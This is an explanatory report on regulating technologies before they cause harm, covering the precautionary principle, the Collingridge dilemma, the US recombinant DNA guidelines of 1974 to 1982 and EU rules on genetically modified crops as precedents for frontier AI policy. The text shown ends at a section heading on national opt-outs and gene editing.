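# Regulating technologies before they cause harm: genetic engineering, nuclear power, gain-of-function research, drones and 3D-printed guns as precedents for frontier AI

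## What it means to regulate a technology before it has caused harm

Precautionary regulation restricts a technology because of harm it might do, before anyone has shown that it does that harm. Possible examples come from genetic engineering, nuclear power, research on dangerous pathogens, civilian drones and 3D-printed guns. People now cite these examples in the dispute over whether governments should ban or pause frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time) before it causes a catastrophe. One objection to a ban is that societies restrict a technology only after a disaster, so banning frontier AI before one would be unprecedented.

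Regulation has often come only after a technology has caused harm. Asbestos is the usual example. Regulators disregarded the danger while nobody had proved a link to lung disease, and by the time the proof came, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, it was often too late to prevent severe damage. Similarly, millions of polluting cars were on the road before anyone started to clean them up. That example comes from *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article that describes environmental regulation as "often stuck in catch-up mode", dealing with products that are already in wide use and have economic and political interests behind them.

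But all of this supports only the claim that regulation usually follows harm, and the objection is that it always does. One clear case of a ban before harm would refute the objection as stated. It is harder to say whether that case would also be a useful guide to regulating AI.

In this report, documented harm means injury, death or damage on the public record that investigators have traced to the technology itself, rather than to a related technology or a model of what it might do. A precautionary rule restricts a technology because of harm it might cause, before anyone has shown that the harm occurs. A moratorium stops an activity until a stated condition is met. A ban has no built-in end and may cover research, production, sale or use.

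### The precautionary principle

The precautionary principle holds that governments may act before harm is proven. German environmental policy adopted a forerunner, the *Vorsorgeprinzip*, in the mid-1970s. In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2003) pointed to variations on the principle in at least fourteen international documents. Their wordings differ considerably, and writers on the subject often discuss two of them.

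Under Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992), states may not use "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to put off cost-effective measures against threats of "serious or irreversible damage" to the environment.

The other wording comes from a meeting at Wingspread, in Wisconsin, in January 1998. The Science and Environmental Health Network, which convened the meeting, published it in *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998). The 32 participants, who included treaty negotiators, activists and scientists, called for precautionary measures whenever an activity threatens human health or the environment, even if science has not fully established cause and effect, and said that the proponent of the activity should bear the burden of proof. This wording drops two limits that Rio contains: the harm need not be serious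 or irreversible, and the measures need not be cost-effective. The shift in the burden of proof matters more. A government that wants to restrict a pesticide under Rio still has to make some case against it, even if not a conclusive one, whereas under Wingspread the manufacturer has to make the case for selling it.

This is roughly the difference between the weak and strong forms of the principle. The weak form says that uncertainty is no excuse for inaction, while the strong form requires the proponent to prove safety before going ahead. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the proponent has to show safety up to some threshold, where otherwise an opponent would have to show harm up to some threshold. It treats as a misconception some critics' assumption that the strong form demands absolute certainty, which would stop everything. Where the burden of proof falls also affects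 who looks for evidence, because a company that may sell a product until somebody proves it harmful has a reason not to investigate.

There is a range between the two forms, and Sunstein reproduces the legal scholar Richard Stewart's list of four versions. Under the mildest, uncertainty should not preclude regulation. Another keeps activities some margin below the level at which anyone has found or predicted harm. The two strictest apply to activities that might do substantial harm, unless their defenders can show that they present no appreciable risk. One of these requires the best available technology, and the other prohibits the activity. Only the prohibition would by itself require a ban, though the mildest version would allow one.

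Sunstein calls the weak form of the precautionary principle a truism, since no rational society waits for certainty before it acts. Yet he also cites a survey in which nearly a fifth of Americans agreed that no one should take costly steps against global warming until "we are sure" it is a problem, and the asbestos record suggests that officials have reasoned in the same way. The philosopher Daniel Steel, whose argument the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises, thinks the weak form has practical force because it rules out any decision method that stalls under uncertainty. Cost-benefit analysis needs numerical probabilities, so where nobody can supply them, a regulator who accepts the weak form has to decide some other way.

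### Sunstein's objection and the replies to it

Sunstein (2005), in *Laws of Fear*, makes a more damaging criticism of the strong form, arguing that it is incoherent. He takes it to require regulation whenever there is a possible risk to health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and the cost is high. But regulation itself nearly always creates some such risk, so the principle forbids both regulating and doing nothing.

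Sunstein's earlier article uses drinking water as an example. The US government proposed to cut the arsenic limit from 50 parts per billion to 10, and estimates of the lives this would save ranged from about five a year to more than a hundred. But the head of the Environmental Protection Agency worried that the expense would drive people off local water systems and onto private wells with more arsenic. New medicines raise the same difficulty. Long testing protects patients from bad drugs but also keeps good drugs from patients who need them, so it is hard to say which policy is the precautionary one. Sunstein thinks the precautionary principle seems to offer guidance only because people consider only some of the consequences: they feel a loss from the status quo more keenly than a forgone gain, and they neglect a rule's effects on the rest of the system.

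Defenders of the precautionary principle, such as the economist Alan Randall, reply that Sunstein's argument attacks a straw man. They say that most formulations require a severe danger, and that the dangers of acting and of not acting are seldom equal. This reply is only partly fair. Sunstein had already conceded that a risk must meet some minimal standard of scientific plausibility, so he was not attacking the view that any imagined risk justifies a ban. The Wingspread wording is also vulnerable to his argument because it sets no level of severity.

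A better reply, which Sunstein himself makes, is to confine the precautionary principle to catastrophic or irreversible harm. His book chapter "Reconstructing the Precautionary Principle" (2005) proposes an "Anti-Catastrophe Principle" for catastrophic risks to which nobody can assign probabilities. Regulators who face such a risk might do best to follow maximin, which means choosing the option whose worst outcome is the least bad.

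Maximin gives strange results if one applies it everywhere. Suppose that option A yields 7 units of benefit in good conditions and 6 in bad ones, while option B yields 15 and 5. Maximin picks A, because 6 beats 5, and so gives up a possible gain of 8 to avoid a possible loss of 1. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner therefore accepts the rule only under four conditions, which he adapts from John Rawls:

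- nobody knows the likelihoods of the outcomes, or the estimates are very insecure;
- the decision-makers care relatively little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees;
- the options that maximin rejects have unacceptable outcomes;
- the outcomes under consideration are realistic.

Buying insurance fits these conditions, and Gardiner thinks disputes over climate policy are largely about whether the conditions hold. The philosopher Jeroen Hopster, writing on climate uncertainty, observes that scholars of the precautionary principle all seem to want a realistic possibility of harm and not "a far-fetched fantasy". The catastrophic version of the principle matters most for AI. In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue from the precautionary principle that states have a duty to regulate against human extinction by AI, though they grant that scientists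 disagree about how likely extinction is.

Confining the principle still leaves some difficulties. Supporters of a technology that promises a great deal will deny that they care little about gains above the minimum, so in their view Gardiner's conditions are not met. A ban may also carry a catastrophic risk of its own, if the banned technology would have averted some other disaster. Sunstein's objection then applies again, though in far fewer cases.

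### Ex ante and ex post rules

Regulation can also apply either before an activity starts (ex ante), as licences and bans do, or after damage occurs (ex post), as liability and penalties do. The United Nations' Rio Declaration calls for both, with impact assessment of proposed activities in Principle 17 and national laws on liability and compensation for victims in Principle 13.

Ex post rules are attractive because the state need not guess in advance what is dangerous. An operator who expects to pay for damage has a reason to take care, and probably knows the machinery better than any inspector. But the Wingspread participants complained that when damage occurs, the victims and their advocates have the difficult task of showing which product or activity was responsible. Liability also does little about harm so large or permanent that no payment could make up for it, which is one reason some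 philosophers want special precautions against irreversible damage.

Whether a rule is precautionary depends on the evidence of harm available when it is adopted, so an ex ante rule is not always precautionary. A compulsory brake inspection is an ex ante rule, but the legislators who require it can point to a long record of crashes. A legislature could also adopt a precautionary rule that is not ex ante, such as a liability rule for a machine that has never hurt anyone.

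### The Collingridge dilemma

That evidence tends to be poor when a rule would be easiest to impose. The British historian of science David Collingridge gave the best-known account of this problem. Early in a technology's life, few people depend on it and governments could easily change how it develops, but nobody understands its effects well enough to know what to change. The effects become visible once people build, sell and use the technology at scale. By then, companies and customers depend on it and resist control.

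Waiting for more knowledge may also help less than one would hope. *Social Control of Technological Risks* pairs Collingridge's argument with a related one by Ludwig, Hilborn and Walters about resources such as fisheries. Nobody knows exactly how large a catch a fishery can sustain, and political pressure pushes officials to settle the doubt in favour of the larger catch. In this account, interested parties exploit the uncertainty, which can persist long after an industry has matured.

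The dilemma has exceptions, since some societies have controlled technological risks. The same article distinguishes several kinds of success. A new machine may cause harm through a known mechanism, as when an unfamiliar engine emits exhaust whose effects chemists already understand. In civil aviation, engineers build layers of redundant safeguards into standardised systems that competent organisations operate. Risks from scientific research have also proved more manageable than risks from technology in general use. The hard cases involve newly identified mechanisms of harm, dangers that depend on how people respond to an invention, and capabilities so diffuse that it is difficult to say what a rule should cover.

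An early precautionary rule meets little organised resistance but is more likely to be wrong about the danger. A moratorium holds a technology at the stage where it is still easy to steer while researchers look for evidence. This resolves Collingridge's dilemma only if research can supply that evidence. Some of the evidence he had in mind comes only from use, so a stop on use would postpone it indefinitely.

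### Three degrees of "no documented harm"

Whether a rule came before the harm sounds like a simple matter of comparing dates. In practice people mean at least three things when they say that a technology had no documented harm:

- Nothing similar has hurt anyone, and the danger exists only in theory, in models or in laboratory findings.
- A close relative has done harm, but the technology itself has not.
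- The technology itself has done harm, but the harm is small, or people dispute what caused it.

In an invented case, a town bans self-steering hire boats from its lake before the first one arrives. Ordinary motorboats have killed three swimmers there. On another lake, a self-steering boat once bumped a swimmer and bruised his shoulder, though the maker blames the swimmer. Someone who counts only serious injuries from self-steering boats will call the ban pure precaution. Someone who also counts injuries from motorboats will call it a belated response to three deaths. A third person will point to the bruise and say that self-steering boats had already done some harm, though not much. All three have their facts right. If neither the deaths nor the bruise had happened, the ban would rest on theory alone and could only be called precautionary.

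Anyone who cites a precedent for or against a ban on AI can choose whether to count harm caused by related technologies, and usually has a motive for the choice. The safest course is to count only harm caused by the technology itself as documented harm, and to state separately what harm related technologies had already caused.

### Five questions for each case

A date alone settles little, so a fair comparison has to put the same five questions to every case.

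1. What harm was on record at the date of the rule? Accidents that came later cannot have motivated it, however often people now mention them together.
2. How did its makers justify it? They may have feared accidents, but they may also have had moral objections, or worries about security or public trust. A ban with a purely moral ground is weak evidence about how societies treat uncertain physical danger.
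3. What did it forbid, and through which point of control? A point of control is the thing a regulator can actually withhold or inspect, such as grant money, fuel, airspace or a printer. A sweeping prohibition with nothing to withhold may bind less than a narrow condition on funding.
4. How did authorities detect and punish breaches? If nobody was looking, a lack of known violations means very little.
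5. Did anyone revise the rule later, and what did it cost or prevent? The costs leave at least some trace, in abandoned projects or higher prices. Prevention is much harder to establish, because a rule that averted a disaster and a rule against a danger that never existed can leave identical records. A comparison with a country that had no such rule helps, where one exists.

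## Recombinant DNA research in the United States, 1974 to 1982

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species and copy the combination, known as recombinant DNA, inside bacteria. In July 1974 eleven American scientists, including some who had invented the technique, asked colleagues worldwide to postpone certain experiments. Two years later the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded most of this research in the United States, made detailed safety rules a condition of its grants. No one had shown by then that recombinant DNA had caused harm.

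In *A Summary of the National Institutes of Health (USA) Guidelines*, the biochemist Maxine Singer (1977) described a typical experiment. The researcher uses an enzyme to cut open a vector, a small piece of DNA that can copy itself inside a cell. A common vector is a plasmid, a loop of DNA that a bacterium carries separately from its chromosome. The researcher then cuts up DNA from another organism, joins a fragment to the vector and puts the vector into a host cell. As the host multiplies, it copies the foreign fragment too, so a flask of bacteria can produce many copies of a rat gene.

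The usual host for recombinant DNA was *Escherichia coli* (E. coli), a bacterium with other strains that live in the human gut. This worried Robert Pollack, a biologist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, when he heard in 1971 about an experiment planned by Paul Berg's group at Stanford. According to Robert Cook-Deegan's *Do Research Moratoria Work?*, a paper for a US bioethics commission, the group planned to splice a monkey virus called SV40 to a virus that infects bacteria, and put the result into bacteria. SV40 causes tumours in newborn laboratory animals. Pollack feared that a laboratory worker might swallow some of the bacteria, which could then multiply in the gut or pass the tumour genes to bacteria already living there. Bacteria carrying these genes might then spread to other people. Later versions of this fear involved genes for a toxin or for antibiotic resistance instead.

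All of this was conjecture about recombinant organisms, but scientists had evidence about related organisms. They knew that infectious microbes could endanger the people who worked with them. The evidence on SV40 was more reassuring. Doctors in the 1950s unknowingly gave the virus to millions of people in contaminated early polio vaccines, and Singer reported no sign that it had made any of them ill.

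### The Berg letter and the Asilomar conference

Berg dropped the experiment because he could not be certain that he and his staff were safe, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. But in 1973 Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) and Stanley Cohen of Stanford found a much easier way to make recombinant DNA. Scientists at a conference that summer asked the National Academy of Sciences to look into the dangers, and the Academy turned to Berg. According to Time's *Doomsday*, some of the scientists now requesting plasmids planned the same kind of tumour-virus experiment that Berg had given up, and he recalled being "really shocked".

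His committee published its appeal in July 1974. Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues (1974), in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asked scientists throughout the world to defer two types of experiment:

- making plasmids that might give bacteria a resistance to antibiotics, or an ability to form toxins, that they did not already have;
- joining DNA from tumour viruses or other animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself, such as a plasmid.

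They also urged scientists to think carefully before putting animal DNA into bacteria, but did not ask them to stop. They acknowledged that their concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that the moratorium would postpone or prevent some worthwhile experiments. The moratorium, which no government had imposed, was to last until scientists had evaluated the hazards or found ways to keep the molecules from spreading.

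Cook-Deegan knows of no violation of this voluntary pause. That is impressive, given that nobody could punish violators and some prominent biologists thought the fears were exaggerated. But scientists gave up fairly little, because the pause lasted about seven months and covered only part of the field. Katja Grace (2015), in *The Asilomar Conference*, notes that the committee kept its list of paused experiments short partly so that other scientists would accept it.

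The pause gave scientists time to arrange a conference in February 1975 at Asilomar, on the Californian coast. About 150 people attended, most of them molecular biologists, along with a few lawyers and 16 reporters who had agreed to publish nothing until it was over. The organisers confined the discussion to accidents, leaving out biological weapons and the genetic engineering of people. On the last night the law professor Roger Dworkin described the legal liability scientists might face if their research hurt someone, and by Grace's account this frightened the audience into producing recommendations the next day. The organisers had hoped to avoid a vote, but the participants insisted on one and overwhelmingly approved the recommendations. Cohen and James Watson voted against them. Watson had signed the letter the year before but had since changed his mind.

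The conference replaced the pause with containment rules. Scientists would assign physical and biological barriers to each experiment according to its "perceived hypothetical risk" (Congressional Research Service, 1982). The organisers' statement, *Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1975), acknowledged that the technique had no practical application yet. The technique was therefore at the early stage of Collingridge's dilemma.

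### The NIH Guidelines

On the day the conference ended, NIH's new Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee adopted the conference's draft statement as interim rules for federally funded research. It then spent most of a year drafting the full version, which NIH issued on 23 June 1976. Because the hazards were hypothetical, the full version set containment high at first, to be lowered only when evidence justified it.

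The Guidelines combined two kinds of barrier. Physical containment, on a scale from P1 to P4, kept organisms inside the laboratory. Biological containment, from EK1 to EK3, relied on hosts and vectors that would survive poorly if they escaped. EK refers to E. coli K-12, a laboratory strain that does not usually settle in the human bowel.

| Level | Main requirement |
|---|---|
| P1 | Standard microbiological practice |
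| P2 | Extra precautions, such as avoiding procedures that create aerosols |
| P3 | A laboratory with lower air pressure than the rest of the building |
| P4 | An isolated facility with airlocks, protective clothing and showers on exit |
| EK1 | Ordinary K-12 bacteria with existing vectors |
| EK2 | Weakened bacteria or vectors, with an expected survival outside the laboratory of no more than about one in 100 million |
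| EK3 | An EK2 system that has also passed tests in animals |

Some experiments were too dangerous for any of these levels, in the committee's view, because of what would follow if containment failed. The Guidelines told researchers not to:

- use DNA from the more dangerous disease organisms, such as smallpox or Lassa virus, or from certain tumour viruses;
- insert genes for very powerful toxins, such as botulinum toxin or snake venom;
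- make plant diseases more virulent or able to attack more species;
- give microbes a drug resistance that they do not acquire naturally, if this could spoil a treatment;
- release any organism containing recombinant DNA into the environment.

They also could not grow more than 10 litres of an organism known to make a harmful product, unless the advisory committee granted an exception. Britain wrote its own rules at about the same time and did not specifically prohibit any experiment.

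Suppose a researcher wants to isolate the gene for insulin from a rat. If she starts with a mixture of fragments cut from all of the rat's DNA, this is a "shotgun" experiment. It counts as relatively risky because unknown genes, or viruses hidden in the tissue, may enter the bacteria along with the insulin gene. Shotgun experiments on mammals other than primates require P3 and EK2 containment, so she has to work in a low-pressure laboratory and use a host and vector that the NIH director has certified as EK2. As of January 1977, the director had certified only three such combinations.

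The requirements fall as she learns more about the DNA she is working with. If she first purifies the insulin gene to 99 per cent and shows that the sample contains no harmful genes, she may lower one of the two barriers by a step, to P2 with EK2 or P3 with EK1. She may not do this with a less pure sample, even if she copied the DNA in a test tube instead of taking it directly from the rat. Once she has isolated a colony of bacteria that contains the gene, and characterised it thoroughly enough to rule out harmful genes, she may continue at P2 and EK1.

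Experiments with primate DNA required, as a starting point, either P3 with EK3 or P4 with EK2. Nobody had yet submitted an EK3 system for certification, so in practice researchers needed one of the few P4 facilities. Laboratories without access to one could not do such experiments, even though these were not on the list of prohibited experiments.

### Cambridge and Congress

On the evening that NIH issued the Guidelines, Alfred Vellucci, the mayor of Cambridge, Massachusetts, opened a public hearing on recombinant DNA. Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) are both in the city, and he did not think their scientists should settle the matter among themselves. The city imposed its own moratorium and set up the Cambridge Experimentation Review Board, made up mostly of non-scientists, to decide what should replace it. The board met in public twice a week through the autumn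 of 1976, heard researchers explain their projects and staged debates over rival safety rules, as Marc Aidinoff and Kaiser describe in *We've Been Here Before*.

In February 1977 the city council unanimously passed an ordinance that allowed the research under stricter conditions than NIH's, including a local biohazards committee and regular laboratory inspections. Congress enacted none of the controls proposed in the 1970s, but Cambridge's ordinance did become law, contrary to the National Library of Medicine's statement that no federal, state or local proposals did. Unlike the Berg letter, which asked scientists to hold back voluntarily, the ordinance was binding and came from an elected body. It did not drive the biotechnology industry away, and Cambridge later became one of the industry's centres. Aidinoff and Kaiser give some of the credit to the trust that the process created, though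 a city with Harvard and MIT in it might well have attracted the industry anyway.

Congress came close to passing a law. Members introduced twelve bills to regulate the research in the Congress of 1977 and 1978, according to *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States* by Donald Fredrickson, who had to deal with most of the dispute as director of NIH. A committee of federal agencies had concluded that only a statute could extend the Guidelines to all laboratories, and an early bill contained heavy penalties. That alarmed scientists, who had paid little attention until then, and they lobbied hard against the bills. Legislators gradually lost interest, and none of the bills passed.

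### Enforcement and the known breaches

The federal government controlled this research through grant money. The first version of the NIH Guidelines bound only research that NIH supported, although several other federal agencies soon applied it to their own grantees. Scientists who broke the rules risked losing their funding, but this penalty could not reach a company with no federal grant.

Companies seem to have followed the NIH rules even though NIH had no authority over them. Grace attributes this to social pressure, and reports that companies, which had more money for safety than universities, were often more careful. Genentech and Eli Lilly voluntarily sent proposals to the NIH committee for review. The prospect of a federal law presumably also encouraged compliance. But without authority over these companies, NIH could not require them to comply, so nobody can be sure how fully they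 did.

The best-known breach came in early 1977, when Axel Ullrich, a postdoctoral researcher at UCSF, cloned the rat insulin gene with a plasmid called pBR322. NIH's advisory committee had provisionally approved pBR322 in January, but the director had not yet certified it. Ullrich had heard about the approval through a chain of telephone calls and, in Cook-Deegan's judgment, did not understand that approval and certification were different. A colleague made the same mistake with the growth hormone gene.

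Ullrich's delay in destroying the bacteria is harder to excuse. Cook-Deegan writes that Ullrich had known since a laboratory meeting on 4 February that the plasmid was uncertified, yet he did not destroy the bacteria until 19 March, after his department head had spoken to NIH's deputy director. He then cloned the gene again with a certified vector. The laboratory's directors announced their success in May without mentioning the first attempt. The public learned of it in September, when the journalist Nicholas Wade reported it in *Science*. UCSF and NIH investigated and took no further action, though a federal judge in a later patent case relied on facts that both had missed. That judgment was under appeal when Cook-Deegan wrote.

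The episode endangered no one. The uncertified plasmid was safer than the certified vector that replaced it, and NIH certified the plasmid that July. But the episode also showed that scientists who obeyed the rules could fall behind those who didn't. The Harvard Crimson's *DNA Violations* (1977) reported that a Harvard group was taking considerably longer over similar experiments, and that scientists had begun to wonder how the Californians had finished so quickly.

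Charles Thomas of Harvard Medical School came under suspicion soon afterwards. He had helped to write the Guidelines but called the dangers "imaginary". An environmental group learned through the Freedom of Information Act that NIH had no signed agreement on file for his experiments. NIH suspended his grants for recombinant DNA work for five months while it investigated. He was the only researcher at either university whose grants it froze over these allegations. NIH then cleared him of breaking the Guidelines because he had followed the safety rules, although his paperwork was disorganized.

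NIH acted more firmly against Martin Cline, a physician at the University of California, Los Angeles. In July 1980 he put recombinant DNA into two patients with thalassaemia, an inherited blood disease, one in Israel and one in Italy. He lacked the approvals required by the Guidelines and by the federal rules on research with human subjects. Cline resigned as head of his department, and several of his grants were ended early. For three years he had to attach the report on his conduct to any application for NIH funds. Cook-Deegan regards this as the only deliberate violation, and thinks breaking the rules that protect patients was much more serious than breaking the Guidelines.

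Cook-Deegan counts two known violations of the Guidelines, Ullrich's and Cline's. That number is best treated as a minimum, because outsiders brought cases to light (a reporter exposed the UCSF breach and a campaign group raised the Thomas case) and the NIH office responsible for the rules admitted to being "desperately understaffed". Still, the two laboratories under suspicion in 1977 were among the most closely watched in the field, and neither had done anything dangerous.

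### Why NIH loosened the rules

Fredrickson came to think that the Guidelines had needed revision within six months of their publication. Molecular biologists had written them with too little advice from experts on infectious disease, who knew how unlikely K-12 was to become an epidemic pathogen. A laboratory-adapted bacterium needs many abilities to infect people and spread between them, and one inserted gene would hardly supply them all. In June 1977 specialists met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, to review old and new evidence about the bacteria and vectors, and broadly agreed that inserted DNA would not turn K-12 into an epidemic pathogen.

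Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin of NIH planned a more direct test of the original fear by checking whether recombinant bacteria could deliver a working tumour virus to an animal. They chose polyoma, a virus that causes tumours in newborn rodents and does not appear to infect people. They put its DNA into weakened K-12 bacteria and gave the bacteria to mice by mouth and by injection. The mice did not become infected. The result, published in 1979, covered only one virus and one kind of host, but mice are very easy to infect with polyoma, so the test had a good chance of detecting the danger if it existed.

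This evidence was slow to arrive, partly because of the precautions themselves. The Berg letter had asked scientists to defer this type of experiment. Under the 1976 Guidelines, work with DNA from an animal virus required P4 containment unless the researcher had an EK3 host, and none existed. In May 1977 opponents went to court to stop the study, and the government did not win the case until March 1978. Fredrickson later wrote that the Asilomar rules had "paradoxically hobbled" the effort to identify the risks. The restrictions also applied to research that could have eased Collingridge's dilemma in this case.

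Revision was also slow because NIH had promised to update the Guidelines often but had set no procedure for doing so, and every change now led to hearings, environmental assessments and threats of litigation. The advisory committee began work on a new version in January 1977, and the revised rules took effect two years later. They exempted many experiments, reduced the containment required for others and included a process for further changes. NIH relaxed them rapidly in the early 1980s. LeRoy Walters writes in his foreword to Fredrickson's memoir that by about 1982 only vestiges of oversight remained, and local institutions were in charge of those.

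### Was the caution justified?

Scientists now widely agree that recombinant DNA research has proved fairly safe. In a study of what the episode might teach people worried about AI, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Grace concludes that Asilomar probably averted no disaster, because the dangers were close to non-existent. On that view, anyone who calls Asilomar a successful precaution must be judging it by something other than whether it prevented a disaster.

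One possible meaning is that the decision was sensible on the evidence available. Walters, who served three terms on the NIH committee, takes this view. In 1975 nobody had a firm basis for estimating the risk, and the known dangers of ordinary microbes and tumour viruses made caution reasonable. A scientist could also think an accident unlikely and still favour a short pause, just as people insure houses they do not expect to burn down. Grace is less certain. She finds that scientists still disagree about whether their predecessors should have known better, and points out that those who thought the risk smaller predicted more accurately.

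It is also unclear whether the precautions would have been enough if the danger had been real. They might have worked well against a moderate danger but badly against an extreme one. Grace gives the example of organisms that escape from laboratories about once a month, and safety rules that halve the rate. If the organism causes a brief stomach ache, the rules prevent half of the harm, but if a single escape would destroy civilisation, they only delay the destruction by about a month. The weakened bacteria used as a biological barrier also turned out to be hardier than scientists had believed.

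The delay that critics call needless was short. Walters estimates that Asilomar and the NIH committee together set the research back by two or three years at most. As a former member of that committee, he may be inclined to a low figure, but the field grew so quickly that a much higher one is hard to believe. The new rules also did some good, because many biochemists had started working with microbes without any training in how to handle them and now had to learn. Most of the avoidable harm to research seems to have come after 1976, when people already had reasons to relax the rules but no agreed way to do it. Walters also thinks the lack of a revision procedure did more damage than the strictness of the original rules.

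A less flattering interpretation is that scientists regulated themselves mainly to keep legislators out. Grace finds plenty of evidence that many of those at Asilomar wanted to avoid outside control. The organisers refused to publish one working group's dissent at length, and the historian Sheldon Krimsky suspects that they did not want the public to see that the experts disagreed. The people writing the rules also stood to gain from the research. Several of them noticed that scientists tended to think their own experiments were safe and other people's were risky, and Pollack admitted that he would probably have explained away his worries if the work had been his.

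But self-interest cannot be the whole explanation. Berg gave up his own experiment in 1971, years before any member of Congress had proposed a bill, and the 1974 letter made legislation more likely by drawing attention to the danger. Self-interest probably influenced the form of the rules more than whether there were rules at all. Scientists preferred flexible grant conditions, written by other scientists, to a statute. They had a fair argument, since NIH could relax a guideline more easily than Congress could repeal a law, but they only partly got their way. Aidinoff and Kaiser argue that self-policing by experts is never enough to earn public trust, and Cambridge is their main evidence that people other than scientists influenced the outcome.

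Biologists returned to Asilomar in 2025 for the fiftieth anniversary of the conference, and some of them questioned its basic approach to safety. John Marken, who helped organise one of the discussions, writes in *Governance Frameworks for Biotechnologies Beyond Conventional Containment* that the thinking of 1975 largely equated safety with physical containment. The original Guidelines forbade the release of engineered organisms, even those meant for use outside the laboratory. The ban was easy to accept while nobody had such organisms to sell, but it gave later regulators little help with genetically modified crops, which are useful only if farmers can plant them outdoors.

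## Genetically modified crops in the European Union

European law has required official permission for genetically modified (GM) crops since 1990, before any farmer in Europe could buy one. Nobody had traced an injury to a GM crop by then, and evidence about related products was limited and disputed. In 1989, a contaminated food supplement, L-tryptophan, killed dozens of people in the United States. Its Japanese manufacturer had made it with genetically engineered bacteria but had also reduced filtering at about the same time, and investigators never established whether the engineering was the cause.

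The European rules were precautionary from the start. Unlike the NIH Guidelines, they were binding law when first adopted, and they covered organisms intended for release.

### The breeding method as the trigger

*Council Directive 90/220/EEC* (Council of the European Communities, 1990) defines a genetically modified organism (GMO) as one whose genetic material has been altered in a way that does not occur naturally through mating or recombination. An annex lists techniques that count as genetic modification. The directive exempts some older techniques because breeders had long used them without trouble. The most important is mutagenesis, in which breeders expose seeds to radiation or chemicals and look for useful mutations.

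Under the directive, a breeder who wants oilseed rape that survives a particular weedkiller needs authorisation if she inserts a gene from a soil bacterium, but not if she treats thousands of seeds with a chemical that causes random mutations and keeps the plants that survive spraying. Farmers would use both plants in the same way and run much the same risk of ending up with resistant weeds.

The ministers who adopted the directive justified it by saying that living organisms can reproduce and cross frontiers, and that the effects of releasing them may be irreversible. But this is also true of plants bred with the techniques it exempts. The better argument for the distinction is that breeders in 1990 had decades of experience with irradiated seeds and very little with recombinant ones, so novelty was a reasonable warning sign. That argument gets weaker with every year that farmers grow the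 newer crops without harm.

### From application to vote

A company first had to test its crop in the field, reducing containment and enlarging the trials only if the previous step had gone safely. Under the 1990 directive, the route to market then ran as follows:

1. The company sent a dossier, including a risk assessment, to the authority of the country where it first wanted to sell the crop.
2. That authority had 90 days to reject the application or forward it to the European Commission with a favourable opinion.
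3. The Commission passed the dossier to the other governments, which had 60 days to object and had to give reasons.
4. If nobody objected, the first country gave its consent, and the crop could be used throughout the Community.
5. If an objection remained, a committee of national representatives voted on a draft decision from the Commission. Without a qualified majority (a majority weighted roughly by population) in favour, the draft went to the Council of ministers. If the ministers failed to act within three months, the Commission could adopt it alone.

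Under the rules this procedure always ended in a decision, but in practice it did so only if the Commission was willing to approve an application that several governments opposed.

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2001/18/EC* (2001) replaced the 1990 directive but still regulates crops according to how they were bred. It explicitly cites the precautionary principle, whereas the earlier text mentioned only preventive action. It also limits a first approval to a fixed period and requires companies to monitor a crop after approval and governments to stop any unauthorised release. Since 2003, companies have been able to apply for food and feed uses under a separate regulation, under which the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) assesses the crop before governments vote. Governments have rarely reached a qualified majority for or against a GM crop, so the Commission has usually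 had to decide.

### The moratorium of 1998 to 2004

The EU stopped approving new GM crops in the autumn of 1998, although no law required it to. In June 1999, Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg declared that they would block new authorisations until the EU had rules for labelling and tracing GM products. Together they had enough votes to prevent a qualified majority. The Commission could still have forced decisions, but it largely gave up trying.

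This was a moratorium in the strict sense because it was meant to last until the EU met a stated condition. The EU adopted the labelling and tracing rules in 2003, but some governments kept objecting. Approvals resumed in May 2004 with an insect-resistant sweet maize, which companies could import for food but not plant.

In 1999, the evidence of danger from GM crops came from laboratories. That May, John Losey and colleagues at Cornell University reported that monarch caterpillars died more often when they ate leaves dusted with pollen from insect-resistant maize. Later field studies found that caterpillars rarely encounter enough of this pollen for it to matter much. At the time, nobody had documented harm to human health from a GM crop. The governments that blocked approvals mostly argued that the public had a right to know what it was eating and that the existing law was too weak.

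Historians usually attribute the dispute over GM crops partly to bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), or mad cow disease, which spread among British cattle through feed made from the remains of other animals and had nothing to do with gene technology. After assuring the public for years that beef was safe, British ministers announced in March 1996 that the disease had probably infected people. The first large shipments of GM soya from the United States reached Europe later that year.

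BSE was some evidence about how far to trust officials who said a new food was safe, although it was not evidence that GM soya was dangerous. Consumers who could not check the science had good reason to take the officials' record into account. Anyone who cites the moratorium as a case of regulation before harm should mention that the public had just lived through a food scandal in which people died, though a different technology caused it.

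### What the World Trade Organization decided

The United States, Canada and Argentina challenged the moratorium at the World Trade Organization (WTO) in 2003. The EU denied that there had been a moratorium, but in 2006 a WTO panel ruling on the case, *EC-Biotech*, found that one had been in force from June 1999 to at least August 2003, when the WTO set up the panel.

WTO rules on food safety and on plant and animal health require governments to complete their approval procedures without "undue delay". The panel ruled that the EU had broken this requirement, both in general and for 24 of the 27 applications at issue. It did not accept that wanting to wait for better legislation could justify holding up every application for years.

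The WTO panel also ruled against bans that six member states had imposed on products the EU had already approved. WTO law allows provisional restrictions when there is too little scientific evidence for a risk assessment. But the EU's own scientific committees had assessed these products and found no new reason for concern, so the governments could not use this exception.

The panel declined to decide whether GM products are safe, whether they are equivalent to conventional ones, or whether the precautionary principle has become a general principle of international law. The case does not show that Europe's fears were unscientific or that trade law forbids precaution, though people sometimes cite it for either claim. A government that assessed each application on time and then refused it for documented scientific reasons would have been in a much stronger position.

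### National opt-outs and gene editing

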